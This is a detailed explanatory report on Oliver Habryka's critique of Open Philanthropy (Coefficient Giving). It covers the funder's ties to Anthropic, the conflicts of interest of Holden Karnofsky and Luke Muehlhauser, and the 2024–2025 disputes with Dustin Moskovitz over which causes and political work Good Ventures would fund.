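# Oliver Habryka's critique of Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic and its AI strategy

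## The people, organisations and money in the dispute

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that operates the online forum LessWrong. He is also a persistent public critic of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has long directed a large part of the charitable money for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In forum threads and podcasts, Habryka has argued that Open Philanthropy damaged the field it helped to build, through its ties to the AI company Anthropic, its concern for its own reputation and its choice of grants. People often confuse his arguments with those of others.

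Most of the people involved are rationalists, effective altruists, or both. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and raised concerns about AI risk early on. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with given resources, and its donors provided much of the early money for AI safety. The largest of those donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures.

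### Habryka, Lightcone and a lost funder

In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the funding platform Manifund, Habryka recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and that its maintainers had largely stopped working on it by about 2012. By 2016 the site was "basically dead", and in 2017 Habryka set out to rebuild it. Lightcone now also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

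Open Philanthropy paid for much of this. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, meaning a final payment to something the funder plans to stop supporting. Open Philanthropy had also funded Lightcone in September 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* puts that round at $4.5 million, but the site marks its own entry as having failed a source check.

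Then the rest of the money stopped too. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Habryka's appeal to donors from the end of 2024, in which he wrote that Good Ventures would accept no further Open Philanthropy recommendations to fund Lightcone. That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its main institutional backer. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who was himself an early investor in Anthropic. (So Lightcone, too, has relied on an Anthropic investor.)

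Habryka runs an organisation that lost one of its biggest funders, and he criticises that funder. He therefore has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias his judgement, whether or not it does. He also has an older grievance. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had declined to support Lightspeed Grants, his project to help new donors distribute money, and that its staff had discouraged him from such work for years. Another commenter objected that Tallinn was already paying for these efforts and was the natural person to do so. Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy's choice was "not a crazy decision", but he still thought its staff had never properly considered the request.

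Habryka has been fairly open about all this. When Moskovitz joked in the thread that Habryka especially disliked his organisation, Habryka called the description fair but shallow. He wrote that he had "huge respect" for many people at Open Philanthropy and also "many hard feelings and grievances". He thought that a funder in AI can get many things right and a few things wrong and still do large net harm, and he said he felt much the same about many people at Anthropic. None of this makes his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look for a second source for his accounts of private conversations with his former grantmakers. Some of what he reports from those conversations has no second source.

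### How a grant gets made

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are separate organisations with an unusually close relationship. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose not to hire their own foundation staff and instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create the project that became Open Philanthropy. During the Open Philanthropy years, Good Ventures had no full-time employees and relied on GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for research and recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of the organisation's history, its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

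Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* lays out the usual path of a grant:

1. An investigator on the staff finds a promising person or organisation and has a first conversation. For large or complex grants especially, the investigator then writes a short note so that senior colleagues can raise doubts early.
2. The investigator studies the proposal, typically for one to three months: what the applicant would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, how much it would cost.
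3. A fuller write-up goes to the investigator's manager and senior leaders, who decide whether to recommend the grant. The organisation's term for a yes is "conditional approval".
4. Staff send a formal recommendation to a body that can pay the grant. This may be Good Ventures, another outside partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or Coefficient Giving's own public charity. That body carries out legal checks and makes its own decision to pay.
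5. After payment the investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months.

Few recommendations fail at the fourth step. In an earlier version of the same guide, Open Philanthropy counted more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its inception, of which its partners had paid over 99.5%. Most of the rest were cancelled at the applicants' request. The figure leaves out every grant that staff never recommended, so it doesn't show that the donors would approve whatever staff proposed. An investigator who already knows that Good Ventures will refuse a certain kind of work has little reason to spend three months on it.

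"Open Philanthropy will not fund X" can mean either that the staff judged X a poor use of money or that they would recommend it but Good Ventures will not pay for it. The difference matters to a critic because better grantmakers could correct a bad staff judgement, but X would need another donor if Good Ventures refused to pay.

Open Philanthropy's staff and then Good Ventures seem to have limited Lightcone's funding. Habryka wrote in the forum thread that his grantmakers told him in 2023, after six months of delays, that they had no interest in anything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. As far as he could tell, this was a staff decision. Good Ventures then cut off Lightcone's funding in 2024. In the appeal that Pollock quotes, Habryka wrote that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Moskovitz partly confirmed this in *An update from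 Good Ventures*, where he told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka, wanted to keep working with him, and disagreed with Moskovitz. When Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of funding areas that year, it said the decision was "made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy".

Habryka's best-known claim is about how a donor's preferences reach the staff. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, an episode of a podcast that Elizabeth Van Nostrand co-hosts, he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this narrowed what Open Philanthropy could support. He said a project had to be *obviously* unlikely to embarrass the funder or its donor, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, staff were screening out grants that the donors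 might have accepted after a conversation. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided".

The boundary between donor and staff is also less clear than their separate names suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the boards of both entities that employ most of its staff, and Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sit on both. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "not a foundation" and did not ultimately control the couple's money. He also wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, so their input would now shape some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. He praised the donors' "level of deference to staff", but Moskovitz was evidently tired of deferring. "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much," he wrote in the 2024 thread. Given how much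 the two groups talk, a decision attributed to staff after that date may well reflect a donor's opinion, and an outsider usually cannot tell.

### The new name and the size of the budget

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The main reason, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), was that it wanted to advise many donors instead of chiefly Moskovitz and Tuna. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That was about double the amount from other donors the year before, but Good Ventures still provided about four-fifths of the total.

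In principle the change makes a refusal by Good Ventures matter less, because staff can now take the same proposal to other donors. How much this helps in AI safety depends on what those donors want to fund. When the organisation changed its name, it cited two shared funds as models, each of more than $100 million. One was for reducing lead poisoning, and the other was for speeding up economic growth and scientific progress.

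AI safety has meanwhile become one of its biggest areas. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations):

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Individual grants have grown too. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. The funder has also loosened its procedure, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.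 Lightcone's old grants were small by comparison. A funder of this size affects even people who never apply to it, because it helps decide which organisations exist for them to work at.

### Anthropic and Moskovitz's stake

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the leading AI developers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and other former OpenAI employees who worried about how AI was being developed. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic. The company presents safety as its purpose. It has a voluntary responsible scaling policy (RSP) that ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, and it relies on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how dangerous it is. But its critics in the AI safety world say it is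 racing to build the technology it warns about.

The New York Times reported on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that Moskovitz was among the company's earliest investors and had served as a board observer, attending meetings without a vote. Jacobine (2026) reposted the opening of the article on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit.

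The Times put the value of the stake at "billions of dollars". *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report (Pollard, 2026), gives the company's valuation at its market debut as $1.5 trillion. At that price, even 0.1% of the company would be worth $1.5 billion.

Moskovitz distanced himself somewhat from Anthropic. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times, adding that the company and everyone else at the frontier of AI should "slow down and stop racing".

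If the transfer happened as Levine described it, it removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since neither Moskovitz nor Tuna gets richer when Anthropic's share price rises. But it may have left a charity whose budget rises and falls with Anthropic's value. People who care about what that charity can fund would then have a reason to want the company to do well, even with no money of their own in it. Changes in a share price can greatly affect grant decisions without anyone acting in bad faith, as Open Philanthropy's experience with Meta shows. Its available assets fell by roughly half over 2022, and Berger attributed much of the drop to the price of Meta stock, in which Moskovitz was heavily invested. Partly as a result, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of its global health grants.

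Whether the same holds for Anthropic shares depends on facts the couple have kept private: who controls the nonprofit, whether it still holds the stock, and whether it pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Moskovitz called for a slowdown on the day the company went public, which is some evidence against the crudest version of the worry, that his investment keeps him silent. It is weaker evidence about grants, because criticising a company in a newspaper is much easier than funding organisations that campaign to restrain it.

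The stake is also no longer the only link between Anthropic's value and funding for AI safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price, and many employees will be free to sell or donate most of their shares from spring 2027. Two months before the listing, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was starting to depend on their market value. Coefficient Giving's business is advising large donors, and Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the largest, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them regardless of what happened to Moskovitz's shares.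 However, new donors would also reduce Good Ventures' influence over the field, and Habryka and Moskovitz both said in the 2024 thread that they wanted this.

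## The conflicts of interest of Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser

Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, two senior people at Open Philanthropy, had direct ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and Muehlhauser, who led the funder's grants on AI policy, had a seat on Anthropic's board. Critics sometimes treat these ties as proof that Open Philanthropy favoured the company. The public evidence for judging that claim is plentiful on whether each man disclosed his tie, much thinner on whether he recused himself from decisions it touched, and very thin on whether it changed any decision.

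### The OpenAI grant

Karnofsky's ties to the Amodei family are older than Anthropic. In March 2017, when he was executive director, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant instead. It expected most of the benefit to come from a close partnership with one of the few organisations that might build transformative AI, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified.

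Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

There is no sign that anyone recused himself. Karnofsky ran the organisation that recommended the grant, and he took the board seat. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had discussed the grant with its technical advisers, and that their views were a large part of why it ranked OpenAI so highly. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among these advisers. It counted the "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, since they would make communication easier.

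Open Philanthropy's strategy might well have led it to make the grant even without these ties. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was probably the only leading lab that would give a charity a board seat for $30 million. But the ties could have mattered earlier, by convincing Open Philanthropy that the strategy was sound and that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. Such influence would be very hard to detect, even from inside Open Philanthropy.

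People also disagree about what effect the grant had. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that, without it, OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat sooner. He wrote that Karnofsky had used his board seat to encourage the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to establish what difference this made. Another commenter replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, so a lab that can afford more experiments has a better chance of getting a result that attracts a large investor. The grant was substantial for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million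 would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs.

In 2024 a LessWrong user went much further, arguing that everyone involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should have no further role in AI safety decisions. A defender answered that the critic had to show the grant was obviously bad in 2017, not just that OpenAI had turned out badly. He pointed out that when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, prediction markets gave Altman a substantial chance of staying out, which suggests that board seats were worth having. But Altman returned, and most of the board members who had voted against him left. This dispute is mostly about Karnofsky's judgement, because even if the grant was a mistake, he could have made it without any conflict of interest.

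### From running Open Philanthropy to working at Anthropic

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. That same month, Open Philanthropy, citing privacy, took most disclosures of its staff's relationships with grantees off its website and began keeping new ones internal by default. The timing may well be a coincidence, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed up. One forum commenter noted that, unlike some other foundations' policies, Open Philanthropy's did not require staff with conflicts to recuse themselves from decisions. Open Philanthropy considered the conflict internally before deciding on the grant.

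After Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, both Amodei siblings became vice-presidents there. They left to found Anthropic, and he gave up the seat in 2021, citing the potential conflict with his wife's new company. That is the clearest recusal in his career, but it did not reduce his power over grants. He still led Open Philanthropy, first as chief executive and later as co-chief executive with Alexander Berger.

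The years from 2021 to early 2023 therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. Anthropic existed, and Karnofsky, its president's husband, was helping to run a major funder of AI safety, with more authority over grants than he has had since. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic did not go through Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's decisions could still have affected the company, for instance through grants to groups that scrutinise AI companies or send people to work at them. Because of the 2017 change in policy, outsiders cannot tell from the grant pages whether or when Karnofsky recused himself.

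In 2023 Karnofsky took leave to explore working on AI risk directly, and Berger became sole chief executive. Karnofsky then returned as Director of AI Strategy, a job he said involved little grantmaking. In 2024 he left the staff for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He wrote that he wanted to end the confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially as he was "married to the President of a major AI company". His post at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants, but he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being".

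Karnofsky's informal influence probably outlasted his titles. When he left, Moskovitz wrote that the couple's last fourteen years of giving would have looked very different without him, and that other advisers would probably never have raised AI as a cause. Moskovitz also thanked Daniela Amodei for getting Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting, long before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI safety strategy* that the company had not announced the hire but confirmed it when asked. Karnofsky reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and works on the responsible scaling policy, which is still his main job according to his Harvard profile page, *Holden Karnofsky*. By the time he was hired, his only possible formal power over Open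 Philanthropy was his board seat, if he still held it.

Karnofsky stopped running Open Philanthropy roughly two years before he joined Anthropic. A LessWrong commenter left out this gap, describing him as having gone from chief executive of Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and called the move a predictable case of the "revolving door". The gap makes it less likely that he was making grants with a job at Anthropic in mind, but his wife's position gave him a reason to favour the company whether or not he ever worked there.

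### What Karnofsky disclosed, and his defence

Karnofsky has been more open about having a conflict of interest than about its size. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that his wife owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly mentioned the marriage at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure everyone knew about it. One of his posts originally omitted the equity because he expected readers to assume his wife had a lot of Anthropic stock. He then added a disclosure and conceded that he should have included her OpenAI shares from the start. He declined to say how much equity she had and did not think readers needed to know.

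The amount matters, because giving away 80% of a very large fortune still leaves a large one. If Anthropic's seven co-founders hold equal stakes, the 20% that Daniela Amodei has not pledged was worth over $3 billion at the offering price. Readers in 2023 could not have known this figure, but they could have guessed that the sum might become enormous.

One forum user asked how much of Anthropic Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law owned, and added that the prospect of billions for the user's own family would certainly affect their opinions. A moderator warned the user for sarcasm. Another user objected that the forum should tolerate some rudeness from people who raise valuable points, or it would get a false consensus.

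The fullest exchange came after Karnofsky announced his move to Carnegie. A commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people in the world with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. The commenter found this more alarming in someone influencing national policy than in a grantmaker, and asked whether he would sell equity to reduce the conflict. Karnofsky replied that the decision was his wife's, that she had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of the equity, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling would make little difference to his conflict, since he could not claim to be impartial about a company whose president he was married to.

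That last point seems right, and one of Open Philanthropy's critics on LessWrong has also argued that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. But the money probably still adds to the conflict, especially when there may be billions of dollars at stake.

Karnofsky's more substantial defence was about his views. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him. He believed that the things he advocated would almost always lower the value of his family's equity, if they affected it at all. He also warned against inferring his opinion on a particular issue from his marriage, because people who did so had been wrong more than once.

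Karnofsky's statement about a pause is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that he says whatever helps Anthropic. His claim about the equity is harder to assess because it depends on what one compares his proposals with. A voluntary safety policy burdens Anthropic more than having no policy, but it could benefit the company greatly if it replaces a strict law. A forum commenter warned in 2023 that AI companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so avoid government regulation. Karnofsky has answered part of this worry by repeatedly calling voluntary commitments insufficient and by saying that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

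Karnofsky's work still differs from what he would do if he were in charge of the world. He may work on company policies because he thinks a pause is politically out of reach, but the conflict could also have influenced that choice, and he might be unable to tell. In 2023 he wrote that he might limit himself to giving advice with no formal power, or might even decide that the conflict prevented him from working on safety standards at all. Two years later he was writing such standards as an Anthropic employee. His job there at least makes his position easy to understand, since people are unlikely to mistake an employee for a neutral expert on the company.

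### Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board

Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. According to Open Philanthropy, he led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. His seat on Anthropic's board was public, but it still created a conflict of interest. In some ways this conflict was sharper than Karnofsky's, because Muehlhauser helped to govern an AI company while deciding which groups got funding to influence the rules for AI companies.

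Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic announced that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser explained that the seat conflicted with that work and its policy advocacy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #69*, did not accept that this was a real conflict. He wrote that something might be very wrong at Anthropic if serving on its board was incompatible with advocating strong regulation, or if Anthropic thought it looked bad. He suspected there was more to the story and thought the board seat was the more important job.

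A LessWrong commenter agreed with Mowshowitz and added that Open Philanthropy funded very little applied policy work anyway. The commenter had the impression that most of what it did fund was work Anthropic supported, such as research on evaluations, and saw no change in Open Philanthropy's approach to policy when Muehlhauser resigned.

A more ordinary explanation is that policy groups in Washington have to persuade officials that they are independent, which is harder when the person who approves their grants is a director of an AI company. This would be a problem even if Anthropic supported every law they proposed. Muehlhauser may also have given up less than Mowshowitz supposed. Another commenter pointed out that control of Muehlhauser's seat was due to pass in July 2024 to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and could have chosen someone else.

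His resignation ended the overlap, but it doesn't show whether he had stayed out of particular grants before then. None of these critics identified a grant that he made or refused for Anthropic's sake. The pattern the LessWrong commenter described would fit a bias toward Anthropic, but it would equally fit a funder that was cautious about politics.

### What Habryka says about Karnofsky

People other than Habryka made the detailed objections to Karnofsky's marriage and his wife's shares. Habryka's comments on Karnofsky are mostly about leadership and culture, and are often warm. In the 2024 forum thread about Good Ventures, he listed "basically all of Holden's intellectual output" among the work he was grateful for, though he disagreed in very important ways with Karnofsky's leadership of Open Philanthropy and effective altruism.

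Habryka did endorse a general version of the complaint in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington and worked on AI policy. Jimenez listed common criticisms of effective altruists, including that they had conflicts of interest with AI labs, such as their affiliations with OpenAI and Anthropic. She thought this criticism was fair, and Habryka said her analysis roughly matched his thinking. Neither named Karnofsky in that exchange.

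Habryka was more concerned about concealment. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by a prominent effective altruist donor, collapsed in a huge fraud, he thought the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He objected to people in Washington who asked their friends to hide such connections. Karnofsky does fairly well by this standard because he disclosed his connections voluntarily. His wife has been less forthcoming. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a 2025 forum post, quotes her telling Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term a bit outdated, although her husband co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders.

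Habryka's most direct judgement of Karnofsky dates from a 2026 discussion on LessWrong. He credited Karnofsky with building parts of Open Philanthropy's culture that made people less naively power-seeking. He also thought, with less confidence, that Karnofsky would probably have "a relatively sane relationship to Anthropic" if he were not under more pressure than anyone else. Habryka did not say what the pressure was or name a decision it had changed. His opinion of Karnofsky's state of mind was fairly sympathetic, and he did not accuse Karnofsky of steering grants to help his wife's company.

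## The dispute of 2024 and 2025 over what Open Philanthropy would fund

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and that it had no plans to enter new ones soon. The cut was less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, but it set off a long public argument between Habryka and Moskovitz, very little of which concerned Anthropic. The cut also became one of Habryka's main examples of what he thought was wrong with Open Philanthropy.

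### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures didn't say which sub-causes it meant, so commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum pieced together a list: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, some gene editing, and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Several rationalist projects lost their funding too, including Lightcone and SPARC, a summer programme for talented students.

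Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He also warned that staff would set a higher bar for grants that used Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning the time and attention of the people who run it. One commenter asked why research on digital minds should take more bandwidth than technical AI safety, and suspected the word was a euphemism for not believing in the work.

Habryka's main objection was that Good Ventures had ruled out whole organisations because of their association with certain ideas or communities, however good their other projects were. When a funder withdraws from a cause, people expect it to keep funding an organisation's work in other causes. According to Habryka, several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed the exclusions, with occasional exceptions for groups that did only a little of the unwelcome work.

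Moskovitz more or less agreed. He wrote that he had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not tell when a grant was made whether he would later regret it, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either, so he had taken a broader approach. Habryka called this a reasonable summary and said the announcement should have made it clearer.

### Moskovitz's reasons

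Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, and his comments now appear as anonymous. In them he repeatedly rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description of his motives. He wrote that controversial grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money.

When someone suggested that Moskovitz give money to an independent regranting body and let it take the blame, he replied that the public would still hold him responsible. As one example, he said that many people in San Francisco resented him and Tuna for supposedly supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not even voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

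His doubts about insect welfare were different, because he saw it as competing with work on chickens, cows and pigs, and he was still unconvinced after thinking about it for a long time. He also said he no longer wanted to discover he had paid for a platform for somebody he "personally" loathed. That sounds at least as much like a moral objection as a worry about what other people would think.

Habryka replied that the odd research had drawn many of the smartest and most ethical people to the field, along with donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He argued that the movement would lose money and respect if it dropped this research. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka could instead treat the episode as evidence of how these ideas came across to people he might want to persuade. Habryka agreed that he should update his views somewhat. He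 also told Moskovitz that he considered the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world".

Moskovitz trusted Habryka's account of how people felt and conceded that his own decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and promised to try to reduce it.

### Dickens's accusation and Habryka's answer

That autumn Michael Dickens, a writer in the effective altruism community, argued on LessWrong that people could not trust Open Philanthropy on AI safety. He thought it was reluctant to do anything to stop the companies racing to build dangerous AI, or to fund others who would try. He pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, the chance that Open Philanthropy employees would also profit from faster AI progress, and friendships between senior people at the two organisations. He did not name a grant that these ties had changed.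 Until about a year earlier, Dickens had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for careful analysis, and he still thought it was probably good on other causes.

Habryka agreed with Dickens but thought the problems were "substantially broader". He warned that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide what they were doing, and that he was more likely than usual to be wrong. His first example was that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement in the Democratic Party, not to conflicts of interest. Moskovitz is one of the party's largest donors.

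If Dickens was right, Open Philanthropy could have fixed much of the problem by cutting its ties to Anthropic. On Habryka's account, that would have left most of the trouble in place, because it came from how a nervous donor's preferences reached applicants:

1. Moskovitz does not want to be associated with certain people, ideas or political positions.
2. Staff can't publish a list of these, since the list itself would annoy people and embarrass him.
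3. Applicants never hear a rule. They see who loses funding and guess why.
4. Those who guess well avoid anything that might cause trouble. The rest get less and less money, or none.

Habryka thought this did the most harm in AI policy. In his view, an organisation that relied on Open Philanthropy would avoid working with Republicans if it feared losing all its funding, and AI safety would become a partisan issue as a result.

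The best evidence for the second step came from Moskovitz, who had told the forum that he would not explain specific decisions because people used the extra information to attack him: "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." However, he was talking about attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue over every boundary, whereas Habryka had described a fear of offending outsiders.

The evidence for the last two steps is weaker. Habryka said that several organisations had received strong hints that they could lose all their funding for entering an unwelcome area, but he did not feel free to name most of them. Another critic in the thread called his description "pretty accurate". Self-censorship is also hard to document, because an organisation that trims its plans to please a funder has good reason not to say so.

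Some commenters disagreed with Habryka about how much this mattered. One would gladly have given up a lot of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding if doing so gave it more political influence, because the coming presidential election seemed extremely important and most technical safety work had moved into the AI companies anyway. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy would have very little influence on who won, and that quietly avoiding one party misled everybody who relied on its money. Another commenter thought a funder should be building up research outside the companies precisely because so much of it was happening inside them.

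Someone else suspected the explanation was simply that the field was small and had few projects worth funding. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy's technical grants had been limited, at roughly $50 million a year in a field he put at about $400 million. But he considered it by far the biggest funder once its spending on policy and training was included.

### Right-of-centre policy work

Habryka had to narrow his political claim almost immediately. A commenter mentioned the Horizon Fellowship, an Open Philanthropy grantee that places fellows in the offices of both Democratic and Republican members of Congress. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, and said many of its staff would love to fund more on the right. But he expected Horizon's funding to be at risk if an alumnus became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, and he did not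 think the same was true for a prominent Democrat.

Muehlhauser answered this and other complaints after the November 2024 election. He wrote that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was "especially urgent and neglected", and that his team regularly recommended such work to several funders. A forum user called Jason noted that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and far from Habryka's "even slightly right of center".

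So there was a restriction, but it was narrower than Habryka had first claimed. One critic fairly complained that many readers of Muehlhauser's original post would have concluded there was none.

Muehlhauser thought it made little practical difference, because his team had spent years looking for good right-of-centre proposals and had found only a few. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that many good conservative projects were going unfunded, but a weaker one to Habryka. His theory predicts a shortage of proposals, because fewer people will start such organisations if they believe the main donor will refuse them.

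The other donors' ability to make up for Good Ventures' refusals also depends on how much they give. The same critic estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Open Philanthropy's later figures imply that other donors gave roughly $100 million in 2024. If Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year, as the critic thought, its share was nearer 85%. The critic wanted to exclude money that other donors would have given anyway, which would raise that share. On either estimate, an organisation that Good Ventures refused to fund had lost access to most of the money.

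On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and would again consider research on digital minds. He did not think this was a huge change, given how much Open Philanthropy was now doing with other donors. But it came sixteen months after the original announcement and reversed two of the restrictions Habryka had complained about most.

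### Criticising Anthropic and trusting the labs

Although the thread began with Anthropic, Habryka said relatively little about the company. He thought grantees could freely criticise OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy's relationship with it had collapsed after the board fired Altman, leaving nothing to protect. He considered criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". Grantees could mix praise with complaints, but Open Philanthropy would see it as poor judgement to say that Anthropic was harming the world or ought to stop. Habryka added that the funder "used to be really crazy about this" and had become more reasonable. He did not think its concern for reputation did the most damage in its handling of the AI companies.

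He did describe one case in which conflicts of interest changed where money went, though it did not involve favouring Anthropic. METR, which runs evaluations, and ARC, Paul Christiano's research organisation, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts. ARC's conflict of interest arose from a tie between Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The two organisations therefore took a very large share of the money available from other donors, which left everybody else more dependent on Open Philanthropy and increased its power.

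Another commenter in the Dickens thread made a sharper charge, that Open Philanthropy was too friendly to the labs. This commenter minded "playing politics" less than Habryka did, but thought that "a bias toward trusting labs" largely explained the focus on evaluations and responsible scaling policies. The commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered many talented people into this work, and predicted that the field would come to regret it. The commenter also reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about AI, although this had become less common, and thought it would probably defend this by saying that those people were too inexperienced and could do harm.

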